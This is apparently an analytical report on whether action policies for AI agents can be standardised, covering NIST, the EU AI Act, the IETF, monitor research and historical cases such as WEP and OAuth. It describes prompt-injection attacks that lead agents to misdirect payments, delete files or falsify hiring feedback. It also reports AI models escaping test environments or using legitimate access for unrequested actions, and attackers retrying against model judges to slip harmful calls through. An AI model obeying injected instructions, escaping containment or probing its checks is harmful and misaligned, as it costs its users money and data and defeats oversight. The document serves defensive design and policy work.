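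Control overlays could have more effect on federal agencies. The agencies already base their security programmes on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by adding, removing or adjusting controls. If NIST finished an overlay for AI agents, an agency could add it to its existing assessments without waiting for a new law.

That overlay is still some way off. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned five documents, with the one on agents last. It intended to publish drafts of the first two by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". In October, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered the January outline and described the agent overlays as proposed use cases. The page's new title follows an executive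 order of 29 September that requires federal bodies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will fail, but it shows roughly how detailed an overlay would be. In its example for the control "least privilege", an organisation identifies the minimum access that each user, service and model needs. An agent overlay written this way could require a company to limit its agent's email access, but the company would still decide whether Lee's agent may write to Ana. NIST plans to release the finished overlays in machine-readable form. They would list controls but, unlike SCAP's tests, would not enable a scanner to check whether a product enforces them.

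On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks against agents, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards common names for attacks, much as ATT&CK did for endpoint vendors.

### Whether the EU's standards reach tool calls

The EU's AI Act is binding law, so it could have much more effect than NIST's voluntary work. It sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities must then presume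 that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but without that presumption.

The standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and it set a second deadline after they missed the first. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, puts the second deadline at August 2025, while a presentation from the Council of the EU puts it at August 2026. Most of the standards missed both deadlines. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well. The committee would then deal with any comments from the consultation in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*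 (2025).

In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules, partly because companies still had no standards to follow. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Even if that criticism is too harsh, a regulator that relies on a standards committee for the details has to wait for the committee to finish them.

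One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others are still in development. One of them, on risk management, went out for consultation in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

EN 18286 covers how an organisation that provides AI systems should set up, run and improve its quality management, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It does not cover individual tool calls. A company that sells a hiring agent might need a written procedure for deciding which emails the agent may send and for reviewing mistakes. It could implement that procedure with ACS, AuthZEN or code that nobody outside the company can read.

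Later standards may come closer. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow human oversight, and the Commission has requested standards on both. A logging standard could specify that a hiring agent must record each rejection email and the person who approved it. That would favour products that check actions at a known point, but it would not require those products to share a policy language or request format. Lee's agent, which takes notes and sends messages, would not normally count as high-risk.

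The Act also has rules for the general-purpose models that run most agents, and these already apply. The European Parliament's researchers note that as of October the Commission had not requested any standards for them. Instead, the Commission points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which does not bring the legal presumption. In any case, the rules apply to the companies that supply the models, and those companies do not set their customers' email policies.

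### Whether the summer's incidents are a comparable trigger

In the summer of 2026, AI models got into the systems of real organisations while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others were testing them. Like the SolarWinds attack, these incidents drew in security agencies and turned a technical weakness into a political issue, but they have not yet led to a mandate.

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published the main US response, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance so far on securing test environments. After SolarWinds, by comparison, the government took five months to produce an executive order with deadlines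 and a plan to change federal contracts.

Several of the practices would suit an ordinary company, such as giving an agent only the access its task needs, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations, and documenting how the organisation will respond to defined situations and enforcing those responses with software. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. But they do not propose a format for the rules, a list of actions or a test that a supplier's product would have to pass. They encourage developers to bring in independent auditors, whose role would be roughly that of a PCI DSS assessor, except that no card brand could impose a fine.

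The definition of an incident also excludes much of what action policies are meant to prevent. NIST, NSA and CISA count only significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and they treat an attacker's hidden instructions as instructions. An incident could therefore include Lee's agent deciding for itself to email a confidential file to Ana, but not the agent sending it because a malicious web page told it to, even though the company would lose the same file and the same check could have stopped both emails. The narrower definition is reasonable for studying models that exceed their orders, but a buyer who copied it into a contract would leave out hijacked agents.

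Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, separates two kinds of failure in these incidents. In some cases, models broke through the barriers around them. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents stayed inside the barriers but used their legitimate access to do things nobody had asked them to do. Stronger sandboxes are the natural answer to the first kind, but the second needs a check on each action. Bhushan designs authorization systems and so has a professional reason to stress the second kind, but the distinction is sound. It helps explain why the incidents have so far produced more advice about test environments than demand for a common action policy.

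The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The companies have to take the questions seriously because the Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Those rules might lead to better containment at the laboratories, but they would not standardise the controls that the laboratories' customers run.

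The incidents are therefore a comparable trigger for rules on how developers contain models under test, but only a weak one for shared action policies. Another escape would hurt a few model developers most, and each can fix its own test systems without agreeing on a shared format. A stronger trigger would be losses to many customers from ordinary office agents, especially if those losses fell on someone who could set terms for the rest. A bank that had to refund thousands of payments made by hijacked agents would be in roughly the position the card brands were in before 2004.

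### A contract, an insurance policy or a court ruling

The clearest sign that buyers had begun to shape the rules would be a procurement clause that specifies how an agent must behave, rather than one that asks only for "secure" agents or compliance with a recognised standard. A government department could require, for example, that any agent it buys stop before sending data outside the department, request a decision, in a published format, from a policy engine the department chooses, and pass a set of trial actions at an independent laboratory. If suppliers then offered the same feature to private customers, the clause would have done for agents what the 2007 contract language did for Windows software. Since January's reversal, a single clause for the whole US government looks unlikely in the near term, but a large department, a big bank or another country could act alone.

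Insurers could require controls on AI agents sooner because they do not need legislation or a committee. Many already ask companies that want cyber insurance whether they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack on the company. Travelers alleged that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to give up the policy. Companies would have reason to take a similar question about agents seriously if they could lose their cover for a false answer. However, an insurer would need enough claims to know which controls reduce losses, and office agents are too new to have produced many.

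A court could also set the minimum. In 1928, two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have received. Few tugs carried radios as standard equipment, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have lagged in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A judge might reason the same way about a company whose agent sent customers' records to a stranger when a simple check would have blocked the message.

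Such a ruling would push companies to check outgoing messages, but they could use any product to do so. It would lead to a shared baseline only if courts or insurers accepted one set of rules as proof of reasonable care, the way EU authorities must accept a harmonised standard.

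## Whether agent actions are understood well enough to standardise

Courts and insurers could accept a set of rules as proof of reasonable care only if the rules reliably separated harmful actions from ordinary ones. Rules based on the action alone cannot do this for many agent actions, because the same action may be safe in one task and harmful in another. Rules that also use what the agent has read and done can draw finer distinctions, but engineers have not agreed on what information those rules should use.

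### Identical calls, opposite verdicts

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money with a final call that looks like an ordinary transfer. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice and the payment goes to an account in the transaction history. In the other, an attacker's email asks the agent to "pay the March difference", and the payment goes to an account that appears only in that email.

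Some rules can be applied using only the tool's name and arguments, such as the flat ban on outside email for Lee's agent. Others also require the agent's earlier calls and their results, such as the milder version that lets the agent write to Ana until it has read something confidential.

Kekatos and colleagues tested both forms on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the successful attacks on the banking agent but also fired in 44% of legitimate runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data caught 70% of the attacks and fired in 24% of legitimate runs. Those false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 25 legitimate runs, but across 700 legitimate banking runs by many models, the second rule raised 75 fewer false alarms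 than the first. The earlier account data also needs protection, because an attacker may be able to write text into it that the rule then treats as genuine.

Even without an attacker, a large share of agents' mistakes happen because a required earlier step is missing. *LEANGUARD* (2026) counts forbidden calls by benchmark agents and lists 411 that were wrong mostly because the agent had skipped an earlier step, such as authenticating the customer. Another 338 changed something without the customer's confirmation, which must also come before the call. By contrast, a check on the call alone would stop the 551 calls that did not fit the agent's own set of tools.

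### What a monitor can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such checks in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has information only about the run so far, not about what the program will do later or would have done with different data. It can therefore enforce a policy only if every violation happens at an identifiable step, after which nothing the program does could make the run acceptable again.

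Computer scientists call such policies safety properties, and "Never pay an account that is missing from the transaction history" is an example. "Answer every customer eventually" is not a safety property, because an answer might still come, so the monitor could never report a violation. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, accept the same limit for the policy engine they built at Google. If an attacker persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call and the engine has nothing to block.

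Secrets are harder to protect than payments. Suppose a company wants to stop outside emails from revealing what is in a confidential file. To tell whether the file influenced an email, a monitor would have to compare that email with the one the agent would have written without reading the file, which doesn't exist. The monitor can enforce a cruder rule that blocks all outside email once the agent has opened the file. This prevents leaks by email, but it also blocks harmless messages, such as a note about lunch.

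Schneider's monitors keep a state, such as a mark showing that the agent has opened a confidential file, and update it after each step, so they do not need a full transcript. Two products will give the same verdicts only if they update that state on the same events. One might set the mark when the agent opens the file, and another only when the file's text reaches the model. ACS leaves this choice to the host, so two hosts could run an identical rule and treat the same email differently.

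### Experiments with rules outside the model

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each task from the user's request. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes to the rules. A solver, a program that settles questions in formal logic, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect at once, while changes that widen them need approval. In the main tests, the researchers approved every widening automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

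CaMeL, another design from 2025, fixes the course of the task before the agent runs. According to Tiffany and colleagues, that restricts it to single-turn tasks. Sapien gives the agent more freedom by describing permitted sequences of calls. If a user asked the agent to refund someone who sent money last week, Sapien's policy would require it to list the transactions first, and would then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

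| System and benchmark | Attacks that succeed without the rules | With the rules | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About as many completed |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | About as many completed |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | 100%, by assumption | 4.8–6.8% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 completed |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | 100%, by assumption | 35.4% | Success rate within 4% of an unrestricted agent's |

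The two systems' figures are not comparable. Shi and colleagues ran live attacks on an agent that sometimes ignored the planted instructions. Tiffany and colleagues assumed the attacker controlled the agent completely and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

Toolathlon, whose tasks take dozens of steps, is the harder test because the attackers' goals involved tools that the task also needed. A plain list of allowed tools blocked 32.4% of those attacks, half as many as Sapien blocked. Most of the attacks that Sapien missed depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote. In one task, the agent had to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wanted it to change a rejection into a "strong hire". A fixed rule can check which file the agent writes to, but not whether the summary is true.

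A low attack rate can also overstate how safe a system is. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that compiles a company's written policy into fixed checks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the software reduced the rate of successful attacks on one model from 46.5% to zero. Yet some payments ordered by attackers still went through, redirected to the user's existing payees. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks, although such payments could lose a company money.

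These experiments are good evidence that checks outside the model work, but much weaker evidence that companies could share the rules, because Progent and Sapien write new rules for each request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends heavily on its rules being correct and complete. Progent does allow a baseline, because an organisation can add fixed rules that run first, and the rules written for a task cannot lift a ban set by the fixed rules.

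The policy engines look ready for a standard. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules in a logic for events over time and ran them on 483 recorded attacks. Three existing engines, one of them developed by a separate team, flagged the same 347. But all three received events that the researchers had already sorted into classes such as financial or destructive. Their keyword sorting matched a person's for 47 of 54 tools. When they tried four ways of sorting AgentDojo's tools, the rules flagged between 26% and 43.9% of legitimate runs, depending on the method. The engines applied the rules identically, so most of the remaining uncertainty lay in how to classify actions, such as what counted as a payment or a deletion.

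### Google's model-judged policies

Google has taken a different approach with semantic governance policies, which it released in preview in November 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a company writes its rules in ordinary language, and a policy engine denies any tool call that violates them or departs from what the user wanted. A language model judges the calls. If the model rejects a call, the engine replaces it with a denial message and logs the model's reasons.

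*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The company's rule allows unreleased results to be sent only to company addresses before the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the controller but denies one addressed to an outside investor and copied to a personal Gmail address. In another case, a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete some drafts, and the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

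A judge can check the copy field, which the short Rego rule for Lee's agent missed. It can also recognise an email tool under any name, so a company could write one rule without waiting for suppliers to agree on tool names, and could use the same wording in a competing product.

The competitor's judge might interpret the sentence differently, though, and the verdicts of Google's own judge "may vary" because they come from a language model, according to Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google. She recommended a trial run before enforcing the verdicts, and advised companies to use the policies alongside other controls and to put any fact a rule depends on, such as the earnings date, in the agent's instructions. The engine does not check streamed responses, which the model sends as it generates them.

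Sapien combines the two methods. Fixed rules determine which tools the agent may use, in what order and with which recipients. When code cannot check a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the engine sends a model one narrow question about it. An attacker who causes the model to answer wrongly can bypass only that condition, not the fixed rules.

### How small error rates add up

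A judge that is right 99% of the time may still be unusable in long tasks. If it wrongly denies a legitimate call with probability p, and a task needs n independent checks, the chance of at least one false denial is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Most AgentDojo tasks take three or four turns and a Toolathlon task takes dozens, but longer jobs could need hundreds of checks.

| Checks in the task | 1% false denials | 0.1% false denials |
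|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

To keep false denials out of 95% of tasks with 200 checks, the rate would have to be about one in 3,900.

The calculation overstates the number of affected tasks if mistakes cluster. A judge that misreads one company's rule may deny ten similar calls in one task and none in the next hundred tasks. The calculation also treats every denial as a serious problem, although an agent can often find another way to complete the task. In Sapien's full Toolathlon test, the agent resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. If agents recovered from false denials equally often, a 1% false-denial rate would leave an unresolved denial in about 27% of 200-check tasks instead of 87%.

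Agents do not always recover so well. In AgentDojo, agents made a permitted call after only 31% of Sapien's denials, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most of these denials blocked the action the task was meant to perform, such as changing a payment, so there was no other way to complete it. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". Retries also create a security risk, because a hijacked agent can use an explanation of the denial to look for a harmful call that the rules permit.

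Blocking forbidden actions can help an agent complete ordinary tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple fixed checks raised an agent's success rate on one benchmark. Without them, the agent sometimes made a forbidden change to the database that it could not undo, and then failed the task. A company should therefore evaluate a check by comparing how many tasks the agent completes with and without it, instead of counting denials.

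If a judge wrongly allows a harmful call one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can make 20 attempts has about an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful call through. Repeating an identical call may work when the judge's verdicts vary, but it doesn't help against a fixed rule, which gives the same verdict every time in the same circumstances.

### What a conformance test could measure

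A model judge's verdicts can vary, so a conformance test would have to measure rates, including how often the judge allows forbidden calls and how often it denies legitimate ones. Engineers should also run each case several times and reword the rules without changing their meaning, because a judge whose verdicts change under those conditions is hard to rely on.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to build the cases. Researchers at Amazon's cloud business ran tool calls in test environments and recorded the results to help decide whether each call complied with the policy. People then reviewed the test sets, which came from 254 scenarios kept out of training. Every forbidden call used a permitted tool, so a judge could not score well just by recognising dangerous tool names. A judge trained with this method reduced successful attacks by 40–44% compared with putting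 the policy in the agent's prompt, and it rejected fewer legitimate requests.

A useful test would need many more cases. If a judge made no mistakes on 254 unrelated legitimate calls, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-denial rate was below about 1.2%. To establish a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 such calls without a mistake. The result would also apply only to the version of the model tested. Suppliers update models often, and they could train a judge on any cases the testers published.

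Two judges could both pass the test without being interchangeable. If each gave the correct verdict on 99% of calls, they could disagree on up to 2%, or four calls in a 200-call task. If a company switched suppliers but kept its rules, the new judge might allow emails that the old one would have blocked, or block ones it would have allowed.

The test would also need realistic histories, which existing benchmarks rarely record. Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approval in any of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs, because the user gives one instruction at the start and has no chance to approve anything later. None of the three security benchmarks they examined recorded real times, so they cannot be used to test a rule such as "a manager must have approved this payment in the past day". In τ-bench, which covers customer-service tasks, 52.5% of the recorded conversations included the user's permission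 before the agent changed anything. So testers can collect such histories, but τ-bench contains no labelled attacks.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a test record have twelve fields: the tool, action, object and recipient; the time and who acted; where the information came from and how far that source deserves trust; the approval and session the event belongs to; and the state of the system before and after. AuthZEN requests have fields for some of this but leave most of the history to an optional context with no agreed contents. If ACS and AuthZEN products could both read such a record, engineers could check whether the products reached the same verdict for the same reason.

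### How far IETF engineers agree

Engineers at the IETF had been asking which parts of agent communication to standardise since at least late 2025, when a side meeting in Montreal drew 125 people in person and about as many online. In January, the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) still left open how an agent could use a person's credentials without exposing too much, and whether constant requests for confirmation would wear users out.

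At the July meeting in Vienna, participants voted 154 to 51 to form a working group on agent protocols but rejected its scope 124 to 38, according to the IETF minutes. They split 124 to 72 on whether the problem was well understood, solvable and useful to solve. While 137 volunteered to write or review drafts and 17 declined, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols, 28 were not, and 40 had no opinion.

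These shows of hands do not bind the IETF, and they concerned communication between agents rather than companies' rules for them. Still, about a third of those who answered were not persuaded that the problem met the first description, although most people in the room wanted the work to go ahead. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proposal's supporters, cautioned that a vote on whether the scope was correct should not be read as showing that it was complete. The chairs took the scope back to the mailing list for revision.

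The proposal did not cover what an agent may do or how to communicate that policy, which is the most important question for action policy. Suresh Krishnan, who helped present the proposal, expected the OAuth group to deal with it. Kathleen Moriarty noted in the meeting's chat that OAuth had proved a poor fit and that rival proposals existed. Dick Hardt described one, which gives an agent a "mission" that links many interactions to a single goal. Ted Hardie replied that a token identifying the mission a request belongs to is different from a token that authorises an action. For example, Lee's agent could have a genuine mission to arrange a meeting but no permission to send Ana the file.

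A separate proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), asked for an IETF session on how to audit agents that act for people across several services and organisations. An audit record could supply the history that a rule needs when part of the work happened at another company. On 6 July the IETF declined to give the proposal a session at its July meeting, but it did not rule that the problem was unimportant. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) revised their design, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, in September, but it remained an individual draft without the IETF's endorsement.

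AUDIT did get a session at the November meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants there were still working on how to identify agents. A joint session of two other groups discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan also worries that detailed records would let companies infer that a person has health problems or is looking for a new job. But more detailed records would make some rules more accurate, so security and privacy conflict here.

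The IETF has made more progress on AI where it has kept the question narrow. According to Flanagan, its group on publishers' preferences does not try to enforce those preferences or detect who ignores them. This narrow scope makes agreement easier, but preferences may achieve little without enforcement, as happened with Do Not Track.

### Why TLS and OAuth are only partly reassuring

Supporters of early standards can reply that TLS and OAuth became indispensable even though they too began before engineers understood the problems well. TLS grew out of the flawed SSL 2.0. OAuth's developers had to fix a security hole in the first version in 2009, two years after its release, and OAuth 2.0, which was incompatible with that version, replaced it in 2012.

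The people who designed TLS and OAuth could leave others to make the hardest judgements, such as whether sending a particular email is a good idea. TLS protects a message in transit, whatever its content. OAuth lets each service decide what its own scopes mean, so Google could define `gmail.send` without asking any other mail provider.

The comparison therefore supports an early standard for the decision request, provided that it allows for history and new versions. It also supports common names for simple facts, such as the time of an approval or the source of an account number. It gives little support to a shared baseline for emails and payments, because whether to allow them depends on the user's task. Rules about technical access need less context and could become common sooner. For the other rules, OAuth's history suggests that companies could agree on how to pass along a label such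 as "confidential" long before they agree on which files should have it.

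## What a premature standard would cost

If suppliers standardise agent policies before engineers agree on how to classify actions, some of their choices will probably be wrong. How hard a wrong choice is to correct depends mainly on how much work other people have built on it. Engineers took more than a decade to get rid of the first Wi-Fi encryption method, and auditors still enforce password rules that NIST has dropped. The flaws in OAuth 2.0 were easier to fix because its developers could replace one part at a time.

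### Why an industry may switch too late or too early

Suppose two makers of agent products would both gain from a common request format, but only if both adopted it. If neither knows what the other wants, each may wait, because the first to switch could end up alone with an incompatible product. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, called this "excess inertia". They showed that it can trap an industry in an inferior standard when companies are unsure of one another's preferences, but not when they know they want the same thing. Talking to each other helps companies whose interests match, but can make the inertia worse when their interests differ.

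A year later, Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, considered the people who already use an old standard. The first to leave it bear most of the burden of temporary incompatibility, so too few may leave. But those who leave also make the old standard less useful to those who stay. Because they do not bear that loss, an industry can also switch too readily, which Farrell and Saloner called "excess momentum".

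Few companies have written rules in any of the 2026 formats, so inertia is still weak. A free product from a large supplier could draw many companies to its format within a year or two. Once they had written their rules in it, inertia would keep them using it even if the format was poor.

### When waiting pays

Twelve agent frameworks and five policy engines need 60 adapters if developers connect each pair separately. With a common interface they need only 17, one for each product, which is 43 fewer. At an illustrative maintenance cost of €20,000 per adapter per year, the interface would save €860,000 a year.

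Let S be that yearly saving, p the chance that the design is seriously wrong, R the cost of replacing it, and t the years of delay needed to discover the mistake. Waiting is the better choice when:

p × R > S × t

Rebuilding 17 adapters at €40,000 each would cost €680,000, less than one year's saving. If nothing else depended on the design, waiting would cost more than adopting it now, even if the design were certain to fail. But suppose 500 companies have also written rules that use the design's field names, and each spends €20,000 on rewriting and testing them. Replacing the design would then cost €10.68 million. A program that translated the rules automatically might cut each company's cost to €2,000.

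| What people have to replace | Cost | One-year wait wins if p is above | Two-year wait wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters only | €0.68 million | Never | Never |
| Adapters and rules, with automatic translation | €1.68 million | 51% | Never |
| Adapters and rules, rewritten by hand | €10.68 million | 8% | 16% |

The formula assumes that waiting exposes the mistake. If a year's delay only halved the chance of a mistake, the 8% threshold would double to 16%. The saving may also be smaller, because few customers want every combination of products. If they needed only 25 of the 60 adapters, a common interface would save eight adapters, or €160,000 a year. Software that translates between rival formats would reduce the saving further. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists such converters as one of four ways to make products compatible, along with decentralised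 adoption, negotiation in a standards body and following a leader.

### WEP: a flaw built into hardware

The engineering association IEEE approved the first Wi-Fi standard in 1997, with an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). WEP encrypted each packet of data using a secret key shared by everyone on the network and a 24-bit number that was supposed to change from packet to packet. That number was too short, because it had only about 16.8 million possible values and a busy access point could use them all in roughly five hours. After that, packets were encrypted in the same way as earlier ones, and an eavesdropper could compare a matching pair to work out their contents.

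In August 2001 the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described a worse flaw. Some values of the number leaked information about the secret key, so anyone who recorded enough traffic could calculate the key. By 2007 researchers in Darmstadt could do this in under a minute, and half of their attempts succeeded with about 40,000 packets.

Publishing a correction was not enough, because network cards and access points did much of the encryption in hardware. In 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, introduced WPA to replace WEP. WPA changed the key for every packet but kept WEP's cipher, so many owners could install it as a software update. WPA2 followed in 2004 with a stronger cipher that older equipment often could not run.

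Many shops kept WEP. In July 2005 thieves broke into the systems of TJX, which owns the T.J. Maxx and Marshalls chains, reportedly through the Wi-Fi at a Marshalls store in Minnesota. Over the next year and a half they took at least 45.7 million card numbers. By August 2007 TJX put its costs at about $256 million. The thieves also took Canadian customers' data, and Canadian privacy commissioners found that TJX had been too slow to replace WEP. The company had begun converting its networks only in October 2005. Keeping more customer data than it needed also contributed to the loss.

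The card brands banned WEP from new payment installations after March 2009 and from existing ones after June 2010, almost nine years after cryptographers showed how to recover the key.

### Password rules: a guess that reached the auditors

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote an appendix about passwords for a guideline that NIST published in June 2004. Organisations mainly took from it that passwords should mix capitals, digits and symbols, and that people should change them regularly.

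Burr estimated a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character counted for 4 bits and each of the next seven for 2, so an eight-character password had 18 bits. If the system required a capital letter and a non-letter character, Burr added up to 6 bits, which would make the password up to 64 times as hard to guess.

Burr based the figures for each character on research into how predictable ordinary English is, because he had almost no data on the passwords people chose. In 2017 he told The Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of what he had done. He said he had asked to study the passwords on NIST's network, but its administrators refused on privacy grounds. He was under pressure to publish quickly and relied heavily on a paper from the mid-1980s.

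The missing evidence later came from stolen passwords. Many people met the rule by capitalising the first letter and adding `1` or `!` at the end, so attackers tried those patterns first. In 2010 Matt Weir and colleagues tested NIST's measure on large collections of leaked passwords and found that it did not reliably predict how well they would resist attack. The same year, researchers at the University of North Carolina examined more than 7,700 accounts whose owners had been required to change their passwords. Given an old password, they could work out the next one within seconds in at least 41% of cases.

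NIST advised against both rules in 2017, after the original advice had lasted 13 years. Its 2025 guidelines prohibit them, but still require organisations to change a password when there is evidence that someone has stolen it. Nobody has a reliable figure for the time the original advice wasted, but if each of 10,000 employees spent five minutes on a new password four times a year, their employer would lose more than 3,300 hours annually.

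An administrator can switch off such rules in minutes, but often has to satisfy an auditor first. PCI DSS still requires passwords to contain both letters and digits. If a password is the only proof of identity, it must also be changed every 90 days, unless the company continuously assesses the risk to the account. A company that followed NIST's current advice could therefore fail its PCI DSS assessment.

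### OAuth 2.0 and its critics

Eran Hammer, the lead author and editor of OAuth 2.0, resigned in June 2012, four months before the IETF published it. He explained why in a blog post (copy saved on GitHub by Strubbl, 2017), writing that the new version had failed at both of its main goals, security and interoperability.

In OAuth 1.0, a program had to present its own credentials as well as its access token with each request. The working group dropped that requirement in version 2.0, along with the built-in signatures, and relied on TLS to protect the token in transit. As a result, anyone who stole a token could use it. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares such tokens to cash.

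Hammer complained that the group had hurt interoperability by leaving too many choices open, such as the type of token and whether it expired. He wrote that "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant". He blamed this on suppliers to large companies, who wanted a framework that fitted their existing systems and, in some cases, a new source of income from customising it. Facebook was still using a draft from 18 months earlier, and he saw no reason for it to update.

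Hannes Tschofenig (2012), who co-chaired the working group, replied that Hammer had left because the group rejected some of his design decisions, and that editors of other standards had done the same. Tschofenig also thought that most web developers should never need to read the specification, because they could use a library that experts had written, as they did with TLS. Google already offered many of its services this way. But Google, unlike a start-up, could count on other people to write software for whatever protocol it chose, so its success did not fully answer Hammer's criticism.

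The flexibility that Hammer disliked also made repairs easier. In OAuth's main method, the authorization server gives an app a short-lived code, which the app exchanges for a token. On a phone, a malicious app could intercept the code and make the exchange first. In 2015 the IETF published an optional protection called PKCE. The app generates a secret, sends a scrambled version of it with the first request, and sends the original when it exchanges the code. A malicious app that has only the code cannot complete the exchange. Services could add this check without replacing the rest of OAuth.

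Hammer predicted that OAuth 2.0 would spread for lack of alternatives and that major security failures would follow within a couple of years. An attack soon supported his warning. Dark Reading's *The Road to Hell Is Authenticated by Facebook* describes how the researcher Egor Homakov combined OAuth with a bug in Chrome to obtain credentials for any app that a Facebook user had authorised. Hammer also expected several communities to develop simpler protocols, but none has displaced OAuth.

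More than 12 years after publishing OAuth 2.0, the IETF collected the main corrections in RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). It prohibits having users type their passwords into another company's app. It advises against the "implicit" method, which put the token in a web address, where it could leak through the browser's history. It also requires PKCE for apps that cannot keep a permanent secret, and recommends tying each token to the software that received it. This last change restores some of the protection that Hammer had wanted to keep.

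Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that these changes may break compatibility with existing systems, but recommend upgrading as soon as feasible. The corrections are also unfinished. By December 2025 the working group was developing Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues' *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (2025), which covers newly discovered threats. OAuth 2.1, which will combine the core specification with the established fixes, reached its fifteenth numbered draft in March 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*. The IETF (2026) reports that at a meeting that month, John Bradley proposed removing PKCE's "plain" option, which sends the secret unscrambled.

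### Whether to extend OAuth for agents or replace it

On 1 June 2026, George Fletcher told the OAuth working group that he had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, too many for one person to digest. Seven dealt with how a person or program delegates authority, and the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) records someone asking whether it was "way too early" to combine them. Several authors had chosen the same acronym for different proposals. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were offering solutions before agreeing on the problem.

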